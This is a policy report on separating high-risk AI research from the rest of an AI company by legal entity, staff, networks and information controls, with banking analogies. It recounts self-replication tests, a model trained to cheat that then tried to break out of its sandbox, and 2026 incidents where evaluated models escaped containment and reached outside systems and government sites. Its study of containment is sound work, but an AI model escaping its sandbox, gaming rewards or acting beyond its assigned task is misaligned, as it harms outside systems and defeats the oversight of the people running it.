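# Ring-fencing high-risk research inside AI companies: separate entities, staff and infrastructure

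## What does it mean to ring-fence high-risk AI research?

Ring-fencing means separating one activity from the rest of an organisation so that trouble in either does not reach the other. Regulators use it mainly in finance and public utilities. HM Treasury's *Safeguarding stability, enabling growth* describes the British version, which requires the largest banking groups to separate retail banking, which serves ordinary customers, from investment banking. In the United States, state regulators often make a utility company keep its risky assets and operations legally separate from its supply of power or water, as the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz explained in his CLS Blue Sky Blog post *Ring-Fencing* (2013). The article behind that post, also titled *Ring-Fencing* (2013), defines the practice as legally taking a firm apart to reallocate and reduce risk. Ring-fencing can, however, move a loss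 from a company's owners to its creditors or the public without making the loss any smaller, and Schwarcz warned that a badly structured ring-fence can push costs onto others.

The same idea could apply to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Some of their experiments could cause serious harm if the model, data or materials got out or were misused. This high-risk research includes tests of whether a model can act alone, copy itself to other computers or help build a biological weapon. A developer that ring-fenced such work would confine it to an isolated unit, either part of the company or a separate one.

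### Why a model is dangerous before release

An AI model of this kind is a network of simple computing units. Each connection between two units has a strength, stored as a number called a weight, and training adjusts the weights until the model performs well. The trained weights are stored in files that a person can copy, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build a model. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process huge amounts of text and other data for weeks or months. In post-training, developers refine the model by alternating between further training and tests. They then combine it with other software, such as a chat interface or tools for browsing the web, and deploy the finished system either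 to customers or only to their own staff.

Staff at frontier AI companies usually use their company's most advanced models for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues). Anthropic made Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattack, available internally at least six weeks before announcing it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists the privileged work that developers give internally deployed models, including AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the infrastructure that everything else runs on.

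A car that has not left the factory endangers few people, so testing it before sale makes sense. METR, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), argued that the comparison fails for powerful AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, gave three reasons:

- outsiders can steal the weights;
- employees can misuse the model;
- the model itself may pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its weights off the company's hardware.

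METR also noted that a company can end the risks of public access by withdrawing the model, and the risks of internal use by stopping that use, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist.

High-risk research makes this worse, because researchers find out whether a model can do serious harm by letting it try, or come close. If a model refuses to discuss pathogens, they learn little about its knowledge of them. They therefore sometimes work with a reduced-safeguard model, whose refusals or other protections they have partly or wholly removed. Anyone who stole that model would have fewer protections to break, or none.

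Developers have accepted that AI models can pose risks before they are released. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development for any model that reached its "Critical" level of capability, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it. In August 2026, after one of that year's containment failures, OpenAI stated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

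### Four layers of separation

"Moving dangerous research into a separate unit" can mean registering a new company or putting the work in a windowless building with no internet connection, so it helps to consider four layers of separation: the legal entity, the people, the computing and networks, and the information.

The legal layer is a separate company. A developer that incorporates a subsidiary creates a new legal person, which can own computers, sign contracts, employ staff and take on its own debts. Under limited liability, the parent ordinarily loses no more than it invested in the subsidiary if those debts go unpaid. The same researchers can still work at the same desks and use the same servers. OpenAI already splits some duties between companies. Blockport reported in *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* that OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for compliance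 with EU rules and OpenAI OpCo LLC for obligations under Californian law.

Separation that exists only on paper can also fail legally, because a bankruptcy court may pool the assets and debts of two affiliates (companies under common ownership or control) and treat them as one. The tests vary by jurisdiction, but *How to construct a "ring fence"*, from projectfinance.law, lists three common ones. Courts ask whether creditors dealt with the companies as a single unit, whether the companies' affairs are so entangled that pooling would benefit every creditor, and whether pooling is necessary to avoid some harm or gain some benefit. A subsidiary that shares its accounts, staff and equipment with its parent gives creditors evidence to argue for pooling.

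Separating people means giving the isolated unit its own staff, and perhaps its own managers, budget and hiring checks. This changes who can enter the unit's workspace, who knows about its work and who directs it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes a top security level at which staff work in only one compartment and transfer out only after a formal review, sometimes with a cooling-off period. Some might have to live on site. A company could adopt a milder version immediately by naming a team and restricting its membership, without registering a subsidiary or buying a server.

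The computing layer determines what a program can reach. Its usual tool is the sandbox. *Sandbox*, a collection of definitions from the US standards agency NIST, describes this as a restricted environment that prevents software from accessing any system resources except those it is authorised to use. A sandbox is usually a software barrier. The underlying machine may well have a network connection that the program lacks permission to use, and a flaw or wrong setting in the sandbox can let the program use it.

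An air-gapped computer has no network connection to the outside world, so people carry data across by hand, typically on a USB drive, as TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* explains. In 2022 members of an industry mailing list on network security debated whether the standard definition, which rules out a physical connection, should explicitly rule out a wireless one too. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, expected the term to mean a separation that nobody could overcome without physical manipulation, which would still let someone carry data across on a USB drive.

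Ring-fencing also covers information, which people outside security work tend to forget. Know-how is much harder to contain than model weights, which are files that a company can keep on a few guarded servers, because it is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the controls with an imaginary researcher who chooses training data and needs to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on it. Under ordinary corporate security, she opens the other team's files and reads the whole recipe. Under a need-to-know rule, the team's leader gives her a summary that leaves the recipe out. At the strictest level, she does not know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through an administrative channel, two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and she receives it on removable media under a two-person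 rule.

A developer can set these layers at different strengths. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a company might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth of five security levels and its know-how at only the second. It could also run an air-gapped laboratory inside the parent company, or a subsidiary whose researchers share every system with their former colleagues. Some proposals would put the work in a shared or government facility rather than a unit belonging to a single developer.

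### Four purposes

How much separation is enough depends on its purpose. A developer might want to stop a model or a dangerous material from getting out, prevent theft, limit the financial and legal damage to the parent company if something goes wrong, or shield the researchers from commercial pressure.

Cutting a network connection helps both to keep a model in and to keep thieves out, but the two risks have different sources. A model can escape during an experiment even when everyone involved is behaving honestly. Theft begins with a person who wants the weights or the know-how, and that person may be an employee who is allowed in the building. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated recruiting insiders and exploiting other weaknesses of staff and process as highly feasible for attackers at all five levels of capability, and a good firewall does little to prevent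 either.

Limiting the parent's losses is a different kind of aim because it concerns what happens after the harm. Corporate structures can do this well, but they sometimes leave other people to bear the losses. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Bankruptcy-Remote Structuring* (2022) notes that some people blame the 2007–08 financial crisis on deals that used separate legal entities to shift risk from the contracting parties to the public. Someone injured by an escaped model gains nothing from the parent's protection and may lose the only defendant with enough money to pay.

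The argument for shielding research from commerce is about incentives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the pace of AI development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management. A team whose budget and promotions depend on a launch date has reasons to call an ambiguous test result good enough. In banking, *Structural bank regulation initiatives* (Gambacorta and van Rixtel, 2013), a Bank for International Settlements paper, lists a similar concern. One possible benefit of separation is that it can keep the aggressive risk culture of riskier activities from spreading to traditional banking. In an AI company, the worry would be that the risk culture of the product side spreads to the laboratory.

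The table shows which purposes each layer serves, counting only direct effects. For example, an air gap can prevent an accident and the resulting lawsuit, but it doesn't affect who pays if an accident happens.

| Layer | Keep a model or material in | Prevent theft | Limit the parent's losses | Shield from commercial pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | No. Incorporating a subsidiary blocks no network connection. | No | Yes, ordinarily, unless a court looks past the structure | Partly, if the parent gives up real control of budget and management |
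| People | Partly. Fewer, better-trained staff make fewer mistakes. | Partly. An attacker has fewer people to recruit. | No | Partly, if product managers do not set pay and deadlines |
| Computing and networks | Yes for a model, no for a physical sample | Yes for weights, no for what staff remember | No. An air gap does nothing about who pays for harm. | No |
| Information | Little | Yes for know-how, partly for weights | No | Little |

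No layer in the table covers every column. The legal layer mainly addresses money, while the layers that could contain a model do not address payment. A company that announced a new subsidiary for its most dangerous experiments would therefore have revealed almost nothing about whether those experiments were contained.

### Which way the fence faces

Ring-fencing can mean isolating either the dangerous activity or the part that needs protection. Bank reformers tried both after the financial crisis. Britain's Vickers Commission put the fence around retail banking, and the Bank of England's *What is ring-fencing?* describes the purpose as protecting consumer services from shocks in the wider financial system. The Liikanen Report, written for the European Commission, instead proposed moving riskier trading into a separate legal entity. Germany required this for certain kinds of trading on a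 bank's own account, according to ICAEW's *To ring fence or not to ring fence*.

The choice affects where the precautions go. Gambacorta and van Rixtel observe that under the Vickers plan the protected bank would hold more capital because it was important, while the Liikanen plan tended towards more capital in the trading business because trading was risky. They also doubt that moving risky trading into separate firms would make the system safer, because those firms could remain closely tied to the rest of the system, as Lehman Brothers was when it failed.

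A frontier developer can ring-fence either the dangerous experiments or the systems they must not touch. The first approach puts the experiments in a unit isolated from both the outside world and the rest of the company. The second leaves the experiments where they are and walls off systems such as the main store of weights or those that train the next model. This addresses one of the worries that Charnock and colleagues collect, that models used internally could exploit privileged access to weights and training systems. It protects the public much less, because an experiment could reach the open internet without crossing the fence.

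The isolated unit needs a copy of the weights of any model it tests, quite possibly one with its safeguards removed. Unless the company deletes copies elsewhere, it then has one more place to guard. Isolation meant to contain a model or keep out spies also makes oversight harder for the company's own safety staff, its board, outside evaluators and regulators. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* already describes limited outside knowledge of the systems that AI companies use internally. This report therefore uses evidence from AI companies, laboratories and banks to assess which of these layers actually reduce harm and how much each one limits oversight.

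## Where is this research done now, and what already separates it from the rest of the company?

Frontier developers do much of their high-risk research in-house. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company ran most of the tests on these September 2026 models itself and used outside evaluators for the rest. The experiments differ a good deal, and how much separation each one needs depends on what it involves.

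### Self-replication and autonomy

Self-replication tests measure whether a model could set up a working copy of itself without help. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) sets a strict standard that requires the model to move its weights, the software around it and the environment it runs in onto other machines without human supervision. A model that could do this would be much harder to shut down.

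Researchers usually test the steps of self-replication separately. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, built RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations that cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy of the model and keeping it running. One task is to pass a financial service's identity checks, and another is to buy computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at getting money and computing power, and struggled to install a copy and keep it running. AISI warned that the tasks are simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

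*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports a stronger result, in which AI agents copied themselves from machine to machine in a chain. The paper notes that a frontier model would also have to take or recreate its own weights, and might then need specialised hardware to run them.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, still rates the evidence that models can replicate themselves as speculative. It finds that two studies from 2025 point in opposite directions, with the paper that introduced RepliBench providing weak evidence against the ability. Neither study showed a model replicating without human help while overcoming a realistic series of obstacles.

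That verdict can be consistent with the 60% figure. If the four stages were independent, a model with a 60% chance of passing each one would pass all four about 13% of the time. In a real attempt, it would also have to avoid detection.

AISI tests autonomy more broadly using software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. The best models almost never finished them in late 2023 but finished over 40% by mid-2025.

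### Biology, on paper and at the bench

The simplest biology tests measure knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test, written with 57 expert virologists, has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored in the 95th percentile of experts.

An uplift trial comes closer to measuring the main worry, because it compares people who have a model with people who have only the internet. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information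 out of the models, despite the safeguards.

Laboratory work gave a much weaker result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work in a BSL-2 laboratory, the second of four containment tiers, for 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half the participants had models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers (separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and can block them) turned off, and the others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

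So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the steps. The models dated from mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence of what a novice could do with a current one.

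Anthropic's recent tests rely more on expert judgement. For Mythos 5.1, specialists in biological and chemical defence worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biology experts' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Anthropic reported that no expert has yet rated a model as equal to a world-leading specialist. An earlier trial compared people writing virology protocols with and without a model. Mean scores ranged from 0.27 for the group without a model to 0.68 for a group using Mythos Preview, according to *RSP Evaluations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results.

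The type of biology test matters more for ring-fencing than the score. The bench trial needed a physical laboratory, though participants were trying to make adeno-associated virus, a common gene therapy tool that is not known to cause disease. The red-teaming exercises needed no laboratory, but they produced written plans for mass harm, most of which the experts rated as largely feasible. A company has to protect those plans as carefully as the model.

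Evaluators can sometimes learn nearly as much from a less dangerous task, such as a defensive one. Anthropic worked with the contractor Frontier Design Group to test whether a model can substitute for scarce expertise. They gave PhD-level biologists, each paired with a specialist in AI models, 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plant specialists' plans from those of the other biologists.

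### Cyberattack, and models trained to misbehave

In a cyber evaluation, a model tries to find and exploit weaknesses in software or in a network built for the test. The model is hard to contain because it can use the same skills to break out of its sandbox. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that cyber evaluations reward a model for persistence and for working around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times, so even rare behaviour will turn up. In 2026, models in several such tests reached real systems outside the test environment.

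Some evaluators avoid the problem by giving the model nothing real to attack. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), a second AI model made up the response to every action that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took. Astra attempted attacks outside its assigned task more often than two earlier OpenAI models, but none of the attacks reached a real computer. A simulation like this is better for finding out what a model would try than for finding out whether the attack would have worked.

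In the other hazardous experiments, researchers start by making a model worse, for example by training it to behave badly so they can study how that behaviour arises. Anthropic trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 real exercises in which a model could earn a high score by cheating. In later simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attacked simulated companies. It also gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same cybersecurity simulations.

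A deliberately misaligned model is probably the easiest of these hazards to ring-fence. Nobody outside the experiment needs it, so the company can keep its weights in one place and delete them afterwards.

### Why the tests need the full model

Most of the other experiments lack that advantage, because they test what the company's strongest model can do. Using a smaller model, or one that refuses, would give the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues, for example, scored refusals as zero when they ran AI models alone on a virology design task, which makes a capable model that refuses look incapable.

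To remove safeguards, researchers either switch off the classifiers, which leaves the model itself unchanged, or use a "helpful-only" version of the model. That version comes from a stage or branch of training that does not include the usual refusal training. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* from SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, calls such versions "railfree", meaning they have no external guardrails and have not learned to refuse.

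Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 for much of its biology testing because refusals were lowering the scores, though even that version occasionally refused. Cyber evaluators remove classifiers because they are designed to block the behaviour being measured. AISI turned off GPT-6 Astra's classifiers for this reason.

The difference affects what a company would have to lock up. A helpful-only version has its own weights, which an isolated unit could keep to itself. When researchers only turn off classifiers, they use the same weights as the rest of the company. Anthropic's public Fable 5.1 and restricted Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Classifiers are separate programs, so a thief who took the weights from the product side would get the model without them. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could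 significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Moving the experiments to another building would therefore leave most of the hazard where it was. The company's best model might not be on sale. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and did not plan to release it.

Reduced safeguards also extend beyond the laboratory. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters in September 2026 that models inside AI companies often had not gone through much safety testing, and that the companies had not deployed internal safeguards (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He did not tie this to a particular incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on a risk report by Anthropic, provides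 firmer evidence from ordinary commercial work. A few contractors at data-labelling companies also got unauthorised access to models, including Mythos Preview, which ran without classifiers to block biological requests for roughly two weeks of that period. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took weights. Ring-fencing the red team would not have covered these contractors, who were paid to label data.

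### What goes to contractors and governments

Developers already send some of their most sensitive testing outside the company. SecureBio received a launch candidate and a railfree version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Earlier in 2026, it spent a week testing two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filter off.

The same few specialists work for several companies and governments. SecureBio and the consultancies Deloitte and Signature Science helped to create several of the biology tests that Anthropic runs. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* also mentions a contract with the US government's testing body and part of another with the European Union's AI Office. Sharing specialists gives competing companies and governments comparable results, but an attacker who got into one small organisation might learn about several companies' models.

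Contractors do not usually need the weights. Under Anthropic's August 2026 rules for outside cyber evaluators, the test environment should by default have no internet access except a connection to Anthropic's interface for sending requests to the model. Evaluators should check these restrictions before every evaluation, monitor the model as it works and state in the prompt what it may and may not touch. Anthropic asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices.

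Government testers sometimes get deeper access than contractors. OpenAI gave the UK's AISI helpful-only models, prototypes of its safeguards and its internal policy on biological misuse, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). AISI could also read the reasoning of the AI models that OpenAI uses as safety monitors. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

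Neither result would have been possible if OpenAI had used isolation as a reason to exclude everyone. But handing tests to a government does not guarantee that they will be contained. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after an incident in its own testing. The institute tightened controls on internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work around the start of October.

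Testing models for nuclear weapons knowledge is the most thoroughly separated work, largely because the law requires it. Much of what experts know about designing nuclear weapons is secret in the United States, so an AI company's staff could not lawfully hold the answers needed to mark a model's work. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, can hold them. It began testing Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, using a model that Anthropic provided in a top-secret computing environment. The two later built a classifier to distinguish dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones, which Anthropic announced in August 2025. The agency supplied indicators of risk that it could share, and Anthropic used them to build a filter for its own products.

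The NNSA arrangement separates people, computers and information, with staff who hold security clearances and systems that are secret. Outsiders cannot read the results, so the public has to take the findings on trust.

### OpenAI

The separations inside the companies mostly serve purposes other than ring-fencing high-risk research. OpenAI's most visible separation is in its ownership. In October 2025 it completed a reorganisation that left a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, in control of OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the owners' financial interests. The foundation appoints those directors, and its Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can stop a release.

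This structure separates some oversight from the business, but the people who run dangerous experiments still work in the same corporate group as the product teams, below the foundation. A model can also do harm during testing, before the committee's power over releases applies, although the committee can ask about earlier stages.

OpenAI has also tried setting up a protected research team. In July 2023 it announced Superalignment, a group led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported the same month, citing people familiar with the matter, that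 the team never received the promised share.

The end of the Superalignment team is relevant to whether a separate team would be protected from commercial pressure, but not to whether isolation can contain a dangerous experiment, because the team was never meant to do that. It had a name, senior leaders and a public promise, but other people still decided each of its requests for computing power. A ring-fenced unit would need control of its own machines or budget to avoid the same dependence.

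OpenAI has gone further in restricting information. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that the company used a practice known internally as "tenting", which allows only named staff to know about a project. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, people on the project had to check that a colleague was also allowed to know about it before discussing it in shared office space. The company also kept some of its technology on computers cut off from outside networks. It was mainly concerned about theft by competitors and foreign spies.

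Tenting shows that a large AI company can keep a project secret inside its ordinary offices. But companies use it to protect commercially valuable work, and the best-known example was an upcoming product. If a company tented a dangerous experiment, the same rule would keep out thieves and some of the company's own safety staff, unless someone added them to the access list.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's equivalent of the OpenAI Foundation is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it set up in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Their special class of shares lets them choose some of the directors, and over time a majority. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026), which gave it many more owners with an interest in its profits. This makes the trust more important as a counterweight, but it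 sits above the entire company, as OpenAI's foundation does, and does not run a laboratory.

The Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous abilities in Anthropic's models, is closer to an isolated unit. *Fortune* reported in September 2025 that it had about 15 people and belonged to the policy division. This puts some distance between the researchers and the managers who ship products, but it doesn't separate them physically, and other staff do similar work. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's internal STEM fellows joined the biology red-teaming for the first time. They tried to design a biological agent capable of mass harm, and reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible.

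Anthropic has typically run training and evaluation in sandboxes isolated from the systems that serve customers. During 2026 it cut the number of people and programs with standing access to model weights and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It also moved its high-risk cyber tests to more strongly isolated environments.

Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and rotated researchers from model training into safeguards and security. Strict separation of staff would have made these moves harder. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. In August 2026, the company was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections, so the separation between protected and less protected models depended partly on people choosing the right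 settings.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind is the clearest case of a laboratory that wanted legal separation from its parent company and did not get it. Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years negotiating for more autonomy, including a legal structure like those non-profits use. They argued that a single company should not control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Google ended the talks. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and the combined laboratory now builds Google's Gemini models.

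DeepMind was already a separate company when Google refused to give its founders control over advanced AI in general. Incorporation alone did not give DeepMind the right to refuse its owner, and a parent that pays for the computers and wants the results has strong reasons to withhold that right. But the founders were demanding much more than a subsidiary to run a few hazardous tests, so Google's refusal doesn't show that it would reject such a subsidiary.

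Meta has a restricted group, but the restrictions are for competitive reasons and protect the people making the product. The group, TBD Lab, is a small team within Meta Superintelligence Labs that builds the company's most advanced models. Press reports in 2025 described it working in a closed-off area near Mark Zuckerberg's office.

Meta's written policy comes closer to ring-fencing dangerous work. Its *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, has a "critical" category for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome. Meta promised to stop developing such models and limit access to a small number of experts, with protections against hacking and theft. These measures separate both people and computing, but a test result triggers them. They may come late, because the staff who trained and tested the model will already have had access.

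### Is any of it in a separate company?

None of the arrangements described here puts dangerous experiments in a separate legal entity, though developers do use separate companies for other purposes. Anthropic Ireland, Limited provides Anthropic's models in the European Economic Area, and an Irish company handles OpenAI's European compliance. These entities give regulators a company to deal with, and there is no sign that either exists to house hazardous research.

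Public documents cannot rule out such a unit elsewhere. A subsidiary's name need not reveal its work, and American rules let listed companies leave minor subsidiaries off the lists they publish. The companies' safety frameworks contain more about what they promise than about how they are organised. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company's practice may differ from its written commitments, so a developer's internal separation could be better or worse than what it has published.

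## Does separate infrastructure contain dangerous experiments?

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation left their restricted environment and reached outside systems, including some belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 20 September, after the first repairs, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI had meant to cut the models off from the internet in both cases, so its record is the best available evidence on whether separate infrastructure works. It suggests that a barrier contains an experiment only if no shared system bypasses it and somebody has checked that it holds.

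### Shared systems and missed warnings

Research jobs at a large AI company usually share internal services, because running a separate copy for every job would be slow and expensive. One such service contributed to the problem in July by linking AI agents that OpenAI intended to keep apart and giving them a route to the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

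A sandbox can work as designed and still fail to contain a model if it lets the model use something less secure outside it. If OpenAI had moved the evaluation into a subsidiary with its own staff, but the subsidiary's computers had depended on the same service, the models would have had the same way out.

The July failure happened during a test of hacking ability, which anyone would class as high-risk research. The September failure happened while a model was training on a task that involved searching for information. A ring-fence around dangerous experiments would have covered the July test but probably missed the September task, because teaching a model to look things up does not sound hazardous. The risk came from the model's general capabilities, so a developer that takes it seriously has to isolate much of its ordinary training as well, and the isolated unit then starts to include most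 of the research division.

The model mainly responsible in July was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. It was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra, the more capable model OpenAI was preparing at the time, was not involved, so again the strongest model was not to blame.

The shared service became unstable and stopped working on 4 July, and OpenAI began handling the problem as a security incident the next day. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company did not discover the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July. A shared service can fail for many harmless reasons, so an outage is a poor warning sign.

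Before August, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on models its staff used and on its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools, so an evaluation could go unmonitored.

Kahn reported that OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of further incidents since disclosing its part in the July attack, some of them affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. The AI evaluator Transluce also said that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to break into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon (2026) reported it in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

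### Walls that existed on paper

By September OpenAI had announced stronger network controls and a rule for responding to alarms. If the monitoring system flagged a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff had 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false. Otherwise the company expected them to pause the work.

On 20 September, OpenAI's monitors detected the model's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported that the automatic shutdown failed and the job ran for another two and a half hours, five times as long as the company's rule allowed. OpenAI conceded that the incident had exposed a gap in its network restrictions, which it had spent the previous weeks strengthening.

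September's incident was less severe than July's, probably partly because of the monitoring. Still, three protections were supposed to apply (the network barrier, the automatic shutdown and the 30-minute rule), and none of them worked as OpenAI had described.

Some of OpenAI's protections were promises about its own conduct. Its Preparedness Framework commits the company to halt development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level until it has specified suitable safeguards. For cyberattack, that level includes devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal and no human guidance. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some AI safety experts thought the models in the Hugging Face incident might already have reached that level. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said for the first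 time that it could not rule out the Critical level for one of its models, Astra. A halt rule of this kind depends on the company deciding that its own model has met the definition.

Other developers' barriers were set up incorrectly. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which its models had reached real systems because network isolation at outside testing organisations was misconfigured, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报. Two affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Meta also disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system, and traced this to a mistake by an independent testing company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) from Rep. Lieu's office.

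Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) distinguishes Anthropic's cases from OpenAI's because Anthropic's models did not technically escape, since testers had accidentally given them internet access. This distinction matters less for judging ring-fencing than for judging the models, because in every case the company believed in a separation that did not exist. Anthropic's three incidents amount to about one in every 47,000 runs, so a developer could test its barrier thousands of times without seeing a failure.

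The Anthropic and Meta cases also count against the idea that moving a dangerous test to another organisation makes it safer. Separate companies were already running the tests, with their own staff and computers. But a network setting was wrong, and the developer whose model was being tested did not control it.

### Stronger isolation

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon allowed code execution again under tighter restrictions, then reviewed its computing jobs to decide which could resume.

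OpenAI's new rules isolate workloads from one another as well as from the outside world. Any job that runs code written by a model now needs a stronger sandbox, and so does any software that a model's output could compromise. OpenAI also removed shared services that it considered vulnerable and cut back standing privileges, which are permissions that people or programs keep even when they don't need them. Its most direct response to the events of July was to design the network so that a break-in at one workload or supporting service should not, by itself, open a path to the internet or to other internal networks.

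OpenAI applied the strictest version to Astra, to models built for cybersecurity and to all other cyber-related work. Protection therefore depends on both the model's capability and the danger of the task, much as biology laboratories match their containment to the organism and the procedure. A rule based only on capability would not have covered the model that caused most of the trouble in July, while one based only on the task would have missed September's search exercise.

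Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI went further in October and ended all live internet access during frontier training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the resulting design. The innermost barrier is a sandbox. It sits inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates the job from the physical machine. A network and cloud perimeter surrounds both and blocks the entire cluster from the internet.

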